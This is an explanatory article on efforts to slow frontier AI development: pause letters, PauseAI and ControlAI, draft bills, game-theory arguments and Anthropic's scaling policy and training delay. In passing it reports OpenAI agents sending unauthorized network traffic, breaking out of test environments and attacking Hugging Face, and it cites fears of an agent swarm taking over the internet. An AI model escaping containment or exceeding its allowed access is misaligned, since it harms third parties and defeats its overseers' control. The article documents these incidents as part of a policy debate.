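# Public pressure and legal limits on training as ways to slow frontier AI development

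## What is being asked for, and who is asking

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Since 2023, a growing number of scientists, campaigners, politicians and company employees have asked for it to slow down or stop. Some fear lost jobs or concentrated wealth, while others fear machines that people cannot control. Many of them believe the companies will slow down only if outsiders force them to through public movements, elections and law. Critics argue that such pressure will fail or, if it succeeds, leave everyone worse off.

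### Training runs and who can afford them

A frontier developer is a company that trains these leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are the best-known American ones. A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that produce nonsense. During a training run, which often lasts months, software repeatedly gives the model data or tasks, measures how far its output falls short, and adjusts the parameters slightly. The finished model goes into products such as chatbots and coding agents. Operating it also takes computing power, but most proposals for slowing AI treat this differently from training.

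Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies. One common threshold is 10^25 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips working together without interruption would need about twelve days. Developers therefore buy chips by the tens of thousands, along with the buildings, cooling and electricity to run them, and few companies have the money. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a draft bill by the US senator Bernie Sanders, includes the finding that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is building a Louisiana data center as big as Manhattan, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

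### The calls since 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable model, eight days earlier. The letter called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute conceded that the list had at first included some names added "incorrectly and maliciously", and said it had since improved its process.

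PauseAI took its name from that letter. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to Goldman (2026) in the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI*. FLI is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads from Berkeley, is a separate organization. Elmore expelled two activists who wanted to break the law in protest, and they started a third group, Stop AI, in 2024. All three groups are small. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, put PauseAI's total three-year budget, across more than 15 countries, at under $600,000.

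The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023 (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, as did hundreds of leading researchers, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). The statement does not commit its signers to a pause or a law, which probably made it easier for the heads of the companies to sign.

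The Future of Life Institute's next large letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, appeared on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. One copy of the statement's own page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute's main site lists 134,015. These counts probably date from different months, so the highest is the best guide to the current total.

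In 2026 the coalition widened well beyond people who study AI. Unions, churches, conservative broadcasters and progressive groups met in New Orleans and issued a declaration of 33 principles in March. FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the supporters, and Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader among the individual endorsers. PauseAI's logo appears beside those organizations' logos on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration repeats the 2025 demand on superintelligence almost word for word. It also asks for independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them (*Say No To Reckless AI*, a page where the public can sign).

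Requests then came from the industry itself. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which requested government help in building the means to slow automated AI research. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. By then, legislators in the United States and Britain had bills to ban superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations also called for pacing. In *Statement*, FLI's response to the UN speeches, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls and asked for practical measures to follow. The newest campaign, Team Human, recruits through YouTube. Its petition, *#TeamHuman*, which the Center for AI Safety will deliver to lawmakers,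 asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements". It displays the combined audience of the video makers behind it, more than 300 million subscribers, but not the number of signatures.

### Six different demands

These calls include at least six separate demands, which overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Amodei joined the September call for a slower pace, yet wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. Both could fairly be described as wanting to slow AI.

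| Demand | What would stop | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Training of more capable models, at companies that choose to stop | Existing products, smaller-scale research, any developer that declines |
| Conditional pause | Nothing at first; the same training, once rivals credibly stop | Everything, until the condition holds |
| Legal cap on training | Training runs above a threshold, unless a regulator permits them | Smaller runs and specialized AI |
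| Approval before release | Release of models that fail a government review | Training, and use of the model inside the company |
| Ban on superintelligence | Work likely to produce AI beyond human ability at most intellectual tasks | Less capable AI, including most current uses |
| Halt to data-center building | New sites and upgrades to old ones | Training and products on chips already in place |

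The 2023 letter called on every leading developer to pause voluntarily at the same time. The Future of Life Institute suggested using training compute to measure "more powerful", and argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how a single company could pause alone. The company would announce that it had stopped frontier training runs, and perhaps small-scale capabilities research, and would move the staff to products and to alignment, the work of making AI act as people intend. If rivals did not follow, it would resume. In theory the companies could do this at any time, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report (Huamani and Chan, 2026), lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles.

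In a conditional pause, a company promises to stop only if the other leading developers credibly stop too. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, Hassabis and Amodei both made statements of this kind in 2026, Hassabis about other countries and companies and Amodei about other countries. The promise requires little of a company until the others stop, so if every developer waits for the rest, training continues everywhere. Irving disputes the common assumption that companies would agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an unconditional one, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, and companies seldom do that.

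A legal cap would move the decision from the companies to the state. PauseAI (2024) proposed one that would cover any general-purpose model with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 operations of training compute, or expected abilities beyond GPT-4's. Under a treaty among all UN members, large training runs and the deployment of models would need approval from an international agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. The cap would not cover narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in scans. The leading developers passed GPT-4 long ago, so these thresholds, taken literally, would now catch every frontier training run. They would also need constant revision, because the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. PauseAI expected that a few thousand dollars might one day be enough to train a dangerous model, and for that case it suggested restricting the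 publication of training methods and the improvement of chips. Those measures would affect far more people than the cap would. By 2026 the group had reduced its public demand to a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty, which da Rui and Fournes call a tool they would give up for a better one.

Requiring approval before release resembles the way governments license medicines. But a developer can train a very capable model and use it internally, even to design its successor, without ever releasing it. A review before release therefore comes late for people whose main worry is AI that speeds up AI research.

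The closer superintelligence is, the more AI development a ban on it would stop. FLI describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but Roussel and colleagues note that the term has no agreed definition. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz took the 2025 statement to forbid any step with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence about. Mowshowitz (2025) argued that because the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence for years, they should expect a sensible ban to hardly affect AI development in the meantime. This argument is weaker for people who expect superintelligence sooner. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes a school of thought that holds that AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. If so, the ban would soon cover ordinary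 frontier training. A regulator would also have to judge, before a training run begins, whether it might produce superintelligence.

Sanders's bill takes the last route, restricting data centers. It would halt construction and upgrades at any site used for AI at scale, and at sites drawing more than 20 megawatts that have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The halt would last until Congress passed laws providing for federal approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, a public share in the industry's gains, and a local veto over new sites, among other conditions. The bill would also bar exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Developers could keep training with the chips they have, so the effect on frontier models would grow as the next generation of training runs outgrew existing sites.

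### The camps, and the inside and outside game

Pause campaigners such as PauseAI want training of more capable models to stop until someone can show it is safe. Economic populists, most prominently Sanders, object above all to lost jobs, higher electricity bills and the wealth and power of a few owners. Conservative critics of Big Tech see a threat to family and faith. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, quoted in Hardin's press release, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Some safety researchers favor working inside the leading AI companies because they think careful people can do more there than after they quit. Opponents of regulation expect limits to hold back useful technology and help rivals abroad. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote,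 warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Safety researchers and campaigners are divided over what activists call the inside game, seeking change by working within an institution, and the outside game, putting pressure on it from outside. In the autumn of 2026 this became a public quarrel over "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the advice that worried employees should leave frontier companies and tell the world why. The essayist Scott Alexander argued against it. According to Buterin, Alexander wants to keep open a fallback in which the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can and use their lead to work on safety. Buterin objects that this amounts to racing. The two sides are closer on the goal than on the method, since Alexander still supports a global pause. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges this in *Scott Alexander’s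 Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, while disagreeing with nearly everything else in Alexander's essay. Da Rui and Fournes want both games played at once, with policy experts drafting rules inside institutions and organizers outside mobilizing voters to give politicians a reason to support those rules.

We need separate evidence on whether the public wants a slowdown, whether public pressure can produce one, and whether a legal limit on training would reduce the danger, because a popular law could do little for safety and an effective one could fail to get enough votes.

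## The argument that the pressure must come from outside the companies

Campaigners for outside pressure on AI companies seldom set out their whole case in one place. Put together from their essays, it has five steps:

1. No company can stop training more capable models by itself without losing its place among the leaders.
2. Safety staff have no authority to halt training, and they depend on the company for their pay and for access to its models.
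3. Legislators act when voters will reward them for it, so experts' proposals fail without a constituency behind them.
4. A simple public demand obliges developers to prove that their systems are safe, and makes moderate rules easier to pass.
5. The public should decide, through democratic means, on something that affects everyone.

Someone could accept all five and still doubt that a mass movement is the best way to apply the pressure. Several people who want AI development to slow down have this doubt.

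### Why stopping alone is costly

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. A company that pauses while its rivals continue may lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and its pause does not make the world safer. Investors add to the pressure to continue. The paper cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed deals for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. These commitments are a bet on rapid progress, and many stretch years ahead.

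Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, tested this kind of reasoning with small games, which are tables showing what each player gains or loses for every combination of choices. She wrote it three months before the first pause letter, when, in her experience, people worried about AI tended to dismiss slowing it down as hopeless. Her simplest game is an ordinary arms race, which fits two AI companies well enough. Each company has ten units of value to lose, and loses one by racing. If only one races, it takes the other's ten units. If both race, neither takes anything from the other.

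Her other version adds danger. If either company races, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and both lose their ten units. If they survive, the results of the arms race are the same as before. The table shows one company's result in each game, averaged over destruction and survival where there is danger.

| What the companies do | No danger | Even chance of disaster if anyone races |
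|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| This company races, its rival stops | +9 | −1 |
| This company stops, its rival races | −10 | −10 |
| Both race | −1 | −6 |

Without danger, a company always does nine units better by racing. If its rival has stopped, the company gains nine instead of nothing, and if its rival is racing, it loses one instead of ten. So both companies race and each loses one unit, although neither would have lost anything if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop does not solve it, because each company does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does.

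A legal penalty solves the problem if it is larger than nine units. With a penalty of eight, both companies would still race and pay it. A company whose rival stopped would gain one unit by racing, and a company whose rival raced would lose nine units by racing but ten by stopping. With a penalty of ten, both would stop and neither would pay. If the regulator caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed eighteen units to deter a company that weighs the chance of being caught. The penalty must also apply to both companies. If one company obeys the law while its rival races outside the law's jurisdiction, the first loses ten units and the rival gains nine. The same problem arises between countries.

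With an even chance of disaster, each company does best by doing what the other does. Stopping is better than racing by one unit if the rival stops, but racing is better by four if the rival races. Two companies that trust each other to stop will therefore both stop without a penalty, while two that expect each other to race will both race and lose six units each. A penalty of just over four units for racing would lead both to stop, and so might good evidence that the rival will stop.

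The companies' incentives therefore depend on how likely disaster is. With Grace's numbers, the game is an ordinary arms race as long as the risk is below 45 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent, each company copies the other, and above 90 percent neither races. Few people at the companies put the danger that high. But in these numbers, which Grace says she made up, human extinction is no worse for a company than losing to a competitor. If a company's leaders considered extinction ten times as bad as losing, they would prefer to stop when their rival had stopped once the risk passed about 8 percent. Two executives who agree about the risk can therefore have different incentives because they disagree about how bad extinction would be.

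Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, she set the chance of doom from badly designed AI at 7 percent and assumed a rival that spent nothing on safety. The best choice was still to put everything into safety because this made the rival much safer, even though it cut the careful side's chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. The player in this model cares how the world turns out. A company that mainly wants to win the market would choose differently, so the model is a better guide to what a conscientious developer should do than to what developers will do.

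A company that stops alone does badly in both games, which is good support for the claim that companies need to coordinate but much weaker support for a mass movement. Both games leave open who should impose the penalty or provide the trust. It could be done by a regulator acting on expert advice, a treaty, or a contract among the companies. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract whose limits on training would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed, much as treaties take effect once enough countries ratify them. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence.

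She also points out that people often coordinate without an agreement. Hardly anyone eats sand, because people don't want to, or wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look odd. If AI research came to seem dangerous or shameful, some researchers and funders would leave the field even if no law required it. A movement could help change how people see the research, but so could a few respected scientists.

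### What safety staff can stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control to mean that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system in time to make a difference, and are accountable if they fail to. Staff who can only warn do not have control in this sense. To show how slowly a warning can spread, the paper cites a case at OpenAI. Engineers noticed in May 2026 that AI agents under evaluation were sending some unauthorized network traffic, but nobody understood how much it mattered until an audit in July.

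Outside evaluators are not much better placed. Anthropic has promised to give some of them permanent access equal to an employee's, and compares the arrangement to bank supervision. But a bank cannot stop its supervisor's pay after a disagreement. The supervisor can also move from questions to warnings to orders, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator who works inside the company and has the right to publish has none of these powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading company that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

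They also ask who pays the people doing the checking. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron and approved its accounts, and neither company survived. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Holly Elmore, an animal-welfare advocate before she founded PauseAI US, had raised a subtler worry in 2023. She thought that safety researchers who rely on AI companies for a salary or model access come to share the companies' outlook, including the belief that only the companies' own technology can make AI safe. She also thought their position baffled the public, since most people do not expect someone who fears a technology to help build it. Evan Hubinger still leads the stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, though he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and has said that the company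 does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Elmore expected outside pressure to strengthen the position of independent evaluators. In 2023, they had to worry that a company would refuse them access to its newest model. She argued that if the public were angry enough, companies would beg for an evaluation to relieve the pressure from voters and the government.

The weakness in all this is that a company could give its safety staff a veto tomorrow. That they lack one is a fact about current contracts and lines of command. Rosenbacke and colleagues start their own remedy inside the companies. Each would first publish the names of the people who can halt training or a release. A contract would then give a supervisor, paid from a fund shared by all the companies, the power to block training runs above a stated size. Legislation would come last. They do not ask anyone to slow down,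 and they leave the public a small part, mostly as readers of what the companies publish. (Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, as they disclose.)

An outside authority can also fail to use its powers. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had many ways to intervene, but it never used the strongest ones, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The risk that regulators won't act may be a better argument for a public movement than the weakness of safety staff. An official who halts a training run worth billions of dollars will face opposition from the company, its investors and possibly the president, and will need political support.

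### The missing constituency

PauseAI's main argument for its own existence is that legislators may not act without public pressure, even when they believe the warnings about AI. Da Rui and Fournes ask their readers to imagine a member of the European Parliament meeting an expert from ControlAI, a group that briefs politicians about superintelligence. The member mostly believes the expert but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and the voters who write to her raise other issues. Da Rui and Fournes report that something similar happened at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament, agreed with the group's position but said she needed more public support.

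On this account, the expert's briefing was fine, but the politician had no reason to act on it. PauseAI wants to give her one by organizing people who will write to their representatives, meet them, and remember the issue at the next election. The letters don't have to be eloquent. Drawing on Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, PauseAI argues that politicians notice how many people wrote and how much trouble they took. Fournes, who used to work in finance, adds that politicians behave like fund managers, who keep their clients if they lose money when everyone else does but go out of business if they lose it alone. So people who are privately worried about AI keep quiet until the worry is respectable.

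Bricmont's remark is weak evidence, since a politician at a campaigners' event can ask for more public support to politely avoid making a commitment. Stronger evidence comes from Leicht, who opposes building a movement. In his 2025 essay *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, he credits public opinion with defeating a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Opponents such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn expressed that opinion, and 99 senators voted to remove the measure. He thinks this worked because senators believed the opposition was genuine.

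Governments have also done a good deal about AI that few voters asked for. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. The article adds that these gains were fragile, since President Trump rescinded the order and the EU prepared to weaken and delay its act. When a critic brought up the US government's 2026 ban on Anthropic's Fable model, which no constituency had demanded, Fournes of PauseAI conceded that policymakers sometimes move without public support. His narrower claim is that they will not adopt a lasting international pause without it, because such a pause would hurt both a powerful industry and the government's own ambitions. He added that when a leader acts overnight without a constituency, another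 leader can reverse the decision just as quickly.

The narrower claim fits the evidence better. Supporters of a pause often mention SB 1047, a fairly mild California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and undergo yearly audits. The frontier companies opposed it, and although the legislature passed it, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Legislators were willing to act, but the bill lacked enough support to survive the industry's opposition at the last stage.

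Even PauseAI does not think a constituency would be enough to bring about a pause. It thinks experts and officials must also agree that pausing is the responsible course, and that someone must work out a plan for enforcing the pause. It leaves both tasks mostly to other organizations.

### One simple demand

Elmore favored the word "pause" partly because it works as a slogan. "Align AI" takes too long to explain, and "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything, including rules the industry would like. "Pause AI" is short, and she thought it hard to misread in a harmful way. It also shifts the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that training a more capable model is safe before they do it. Without a pause, companies may train whatever they like until critics demonstrate a danger in systems that do not exist yet. She expected the demand to help people with more modest aims as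 well, because licensing and monitoring look moderate beside a pause. Whether radical demands help moderate ones is a question for research on protest.

Critics reply that a crude demand will produce crude laws. Elmore answers that campaigners supply the purpose of a law, while legislators and policy experts supply the wording. Grace goes further and argues that badly informed regulation works perfectly well for slowing things down, since obstructing a complicated activity takes much less understanding than making it go well. Elmore gives the example of a US law that requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of certain construction projects before they begin. The law requires only a description, yet the average assessment takes 3.4 years.

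This is persuasive if the aim is to slow AI in general, but less so if the aim is to slow frontier AI. Environmental reviews delay railways and wind farms along with everything else, and a clumsy AI law could hold up medical software while a frontier company continued to train models for its own use. Leicht thinks a movement would make such mistakes hard to correct. Useful policies change with the technology, and thresholds like the ones PauseAI proposed in 2024 soon become unworkable. Experts can drop a proposal when the facts change, but a movement's members may see that as betrayal. They would also struggle to tell whether they were winning. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories could make matters worse, such as a company keeping its best model for internal use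 instead of releasing it.

PauseAI's change from a detailed threshold to a general demand for a treaty suggests that a movement can adapt, but that its demands become vaguer as it does. A vaguer demand is easier for a legislator to satisfy with something that does little about frontier training.

### Who should decide

Some people would want the public involved even if their involvement had no effect on the pace of AI development. They argue that everyone should have a say before anyone trains a model that might endanger everyone. Political theorists call this the all-affected principle. PauseAI's complaint that companies are racing toward superintelligence without democratic consent reflects this principle, as does the condition in the 2025 superintelligence statement that the public must support lifting the ban.

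Grace reaches a similar conclusion in answering safety researchers who told her that calling for a slowdown would betray their friends who build AI. She replied that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so nobody wrongs them by asking them to be careful. She cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 percent. She also disliked how such discussions used the word "we", because even if safety researchers had reasons to stay quiet, most people with a stake in the matter are not safety researchers.

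One objection is that the public does not understand the technology. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that technical and policy people underestimate how well the public can grasp complicated subjects. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the jury, which lets ordinary people refuse the state's request to punish someone. But jurors hear weeks of evidence about one case, and few voters will spend that long on AI. A jury is therefore more like a citizens' assembly, where a small group hears experts and deliberates, than an election or a petition.

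A harder problem is that the people affected live in every country, while a handful of governments could stop most frontier training. A vote in the US Congress would be more democratic than a decision by a few chief executives, but it would still exclude most of the people at risk. A treaty would include more of them, though many of the governments that signed it would not be democratic. Delay also affects people who are seriously ill now and might have lived longer with medicines that advanced AI helped to find. Grace takes this seriously, but suspects that more specialized AI could provide much of the same benefit.

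The democratic argument supports a pause only if most people, once they have thought about it, want one. Voters might decide that the benefits are worth the risk, or that beating China matters more, and anyone who had argued from democracy would have to accept that decision. A few thousand activists cannot speak for the public merely because they are not a company.

### Persuading a few people instead

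*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* argues for concentrating on policymakers and experts. They are quicker to persuade than a whole electorate, which matters if dangerous AI is close. A small audience also makes it easier to keep AI from becoming a fight between political parties. Most people care little about a risk until it affects their daily lives, when it may be too late. The essay's strongest evidence is that governments deal with some dangers, such as asteroids and biological weapons, although hardly any voters ask them to. The writer is unsure of the conclusion and admits that climate campaigners built a successful movement around a risk that lay mainly in the future.

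The asteroid example does not apply very well to AI. Quiet persuasion probably works best where nobody powerful objects. No large industry lost money when governments started to track asteroids, but a limit on training would cost some of the richest companies in the world a great deal.

ControlAI offers a more relevant test, because it takes the extinction argument directly to legislators. By March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and more than 110 British lawmakers had joined its coalition. In Canada and Germany, where it had one employee per country, the combined number of lawmakers briefed rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the group with eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's and Friends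 of the Earth's, and rates it among the most cost-effective options for anyone who takes extinction from AI seriously. The comparison measures how fast each campaign recruited politicians and how many staff it needed. Lawmakers risk little by signing, and so far the signatures have led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment on emergency shutdowns of data centers. ControlAI has shown that legislators will listen to a group without a mass movement behind it, but not yet that they will pass a limit on training.

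Other opponents think a movement would do damage. Leicht argues that politicians listen to public worry about AI because it looks spontaneous. If wealthy donors pay to organize it, opponents can call it astroturf, or fake grassroots support, and dismiss the genuine worry too. Respectable policy groups would be blamed for whatever the most excitable protesters did. He also expects the movement to drift, because few people will join over a complicated argument about losing control of AI. Organizers will instead recruit people angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies, and those people will eventually set the agenda. He would prefer separate groups with narrow concerns, such as workers, artists or young people. His model is Encode, a youth organization that made progress on AI by focusing on child sexual abuse material.

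PauseAI's experience gives some support to the worry about drift. A founding director of its Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI. The branch responds by steering its meetings with politicians back to extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues more hopefully that worries about jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks can help get the larger danger addressed in legislation too. That would depend on the law. A halt to frontier training might satisfy people with many different complaints, but a retraining program for office workers would satisfy only some of them and would not restrict frontier training.

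Campaigners answer that AI will become a political issue whatever they do. Elmore calls this the biggest risk of advocacy, and imagines Donald Trump adopting the phrase "Pause AI" and turning his opponents against it overnight. She thinks nobody can rule that out, and that a broad coalition is the best protection. If people who worry about catastrophe stay silent, she argues, the public will hear about AI only from the industry and from politicians with other aims. She also doubts that rowdy campaigners undermine polite ones. In animal welfare, the Good Food Institute could welcome an investment in cultured meat by the meat company Tyson Foods while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media.

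PauseAI regards ControlAI as a partner, and the two work together in Germany. PauseAI's leaders accept that pressuring a few senior people achieves more when it succeeds. But those people are hard to persuade, and the industry has already spent far more money trying. PauseAI tries to guard against drift and violence with a code of conduct and a license that lets the central organization stop a local branch from using its name. These rules can control who speaks for PauseAI, but not what a government does with public anger once it exists.

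One reader of PauseAI's 2026 appeal warned that leading AI companies could support a ban on dangerous research and then obtain an exemption for their own "safety" work. The reader pointed to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to protect the public from the railroads, but which the railroads may have ended up using to suppress competition. PauseAI replied that a clear demand and careful drafting would make such a trick easy to spot. Quiet lobbying carries at least as much risk of this, since fewer people are watching when the exemption is added.

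This dispute depends heavily on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years if it had ten times the money, though he gave that estimate while asking for donations. Someone who expects superintelligence sooner than that would do better to brief ministers now, even at the risk that the next government reverses what those ministers agree to. If superintelligence is five or ten years away, having voters who would punish a reversal becomes much more valuable.

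## What the companies' own restraint has delivered

The leading developers employ safety researchers, and several have published rules about when they would stop training. If this internal work slows AI development, companies should sometimes have held back a model because they did not yet consider it safe enough. Three such cases became public in 2026. OpenAI stopped training twice after its AI agents broke out of their test environments, and Anthropic delayed one training run. In the same year, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise by any developer to pause.

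### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for preventing catastrophes. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever safety procedures fell behind.

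This promise went further than a conditional pause, because Anthropic would have had to stop even if its rivals carried on. The company appears never to have paused training under it. Its safeguards may always have kept up, but outsiders had no good way to check, because Anthropic both wrote the levels and judged whether it had met them.

Version 3.0 of the policy removed the promise on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's main argument, that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the world might become less safe. Anthropic added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, it also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.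 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred responding flexibly to binding the company in advance.

The main argument is the one in Grace's arms-race game, where a company that stops alone loses everything to its rival. That argument could also have been made in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Anthropic says the difference by 2026 was that neither competitors nor governments had followed. This counts against the theory that a careful company can lead by example, though the example still had some effect. GovAI credits frameworks like this one with providing a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators adopted the idea of a written safety policy, but the promise to stop was the hardest part to spread.

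Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains a roadmap for safety work, risk reports with some external review, recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The company had revised it three more times by the end of May, according to its list of versions. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Many of them now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

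### Six weeks and fourteen days

Nine months later Anthropic did something that resembled the promise it had dropped. Its chief executive had argued for more time in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. At that point, the only step he committed Anthropic to taking regardless of what others did was giving outside evaluators access.

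The November essay went further, announcing that Anthropic had put off the start of pretraining from November to January because it had decided that its alignment and security were not good enough to train the next generation of models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a training run, in which the model learns to predict text. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the decision, and the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic will wait longer if it is still dissatisfied in January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

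Anthropic also announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It calls this waiting period an experiment and will decide for itself which models and which research the rule covers. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists a pause in model launches among the company's other voluntary measures. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought readers were overlooking how much the company would give up under the other measures, which include moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

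Under the old policy, Anthropic would have paused when its safeguards fell short of a published standard. In November it delayed training because its safeguards fell short of a standard it had only recently set. Despite its argument in February, the company was willing to delay a training run while its rivals continued. But nobody could have relied on this in advance, and nobody outside the company can say what would count as ready in January.

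Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It may well be substantial relative to Anthropic's lead, but it looks smaller relative to the company's recent acceleration. According to ABC News, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year but otherwise moved at that doubled speed, it would still achieve about 1.8 times as much as in a full year at the old speed.

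Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is poor evidence of why a price moved, but there is no sign here that shareholders punish a short delay. They might react differently to an open-ended delay.

### Why the forecast delay is only two or three days

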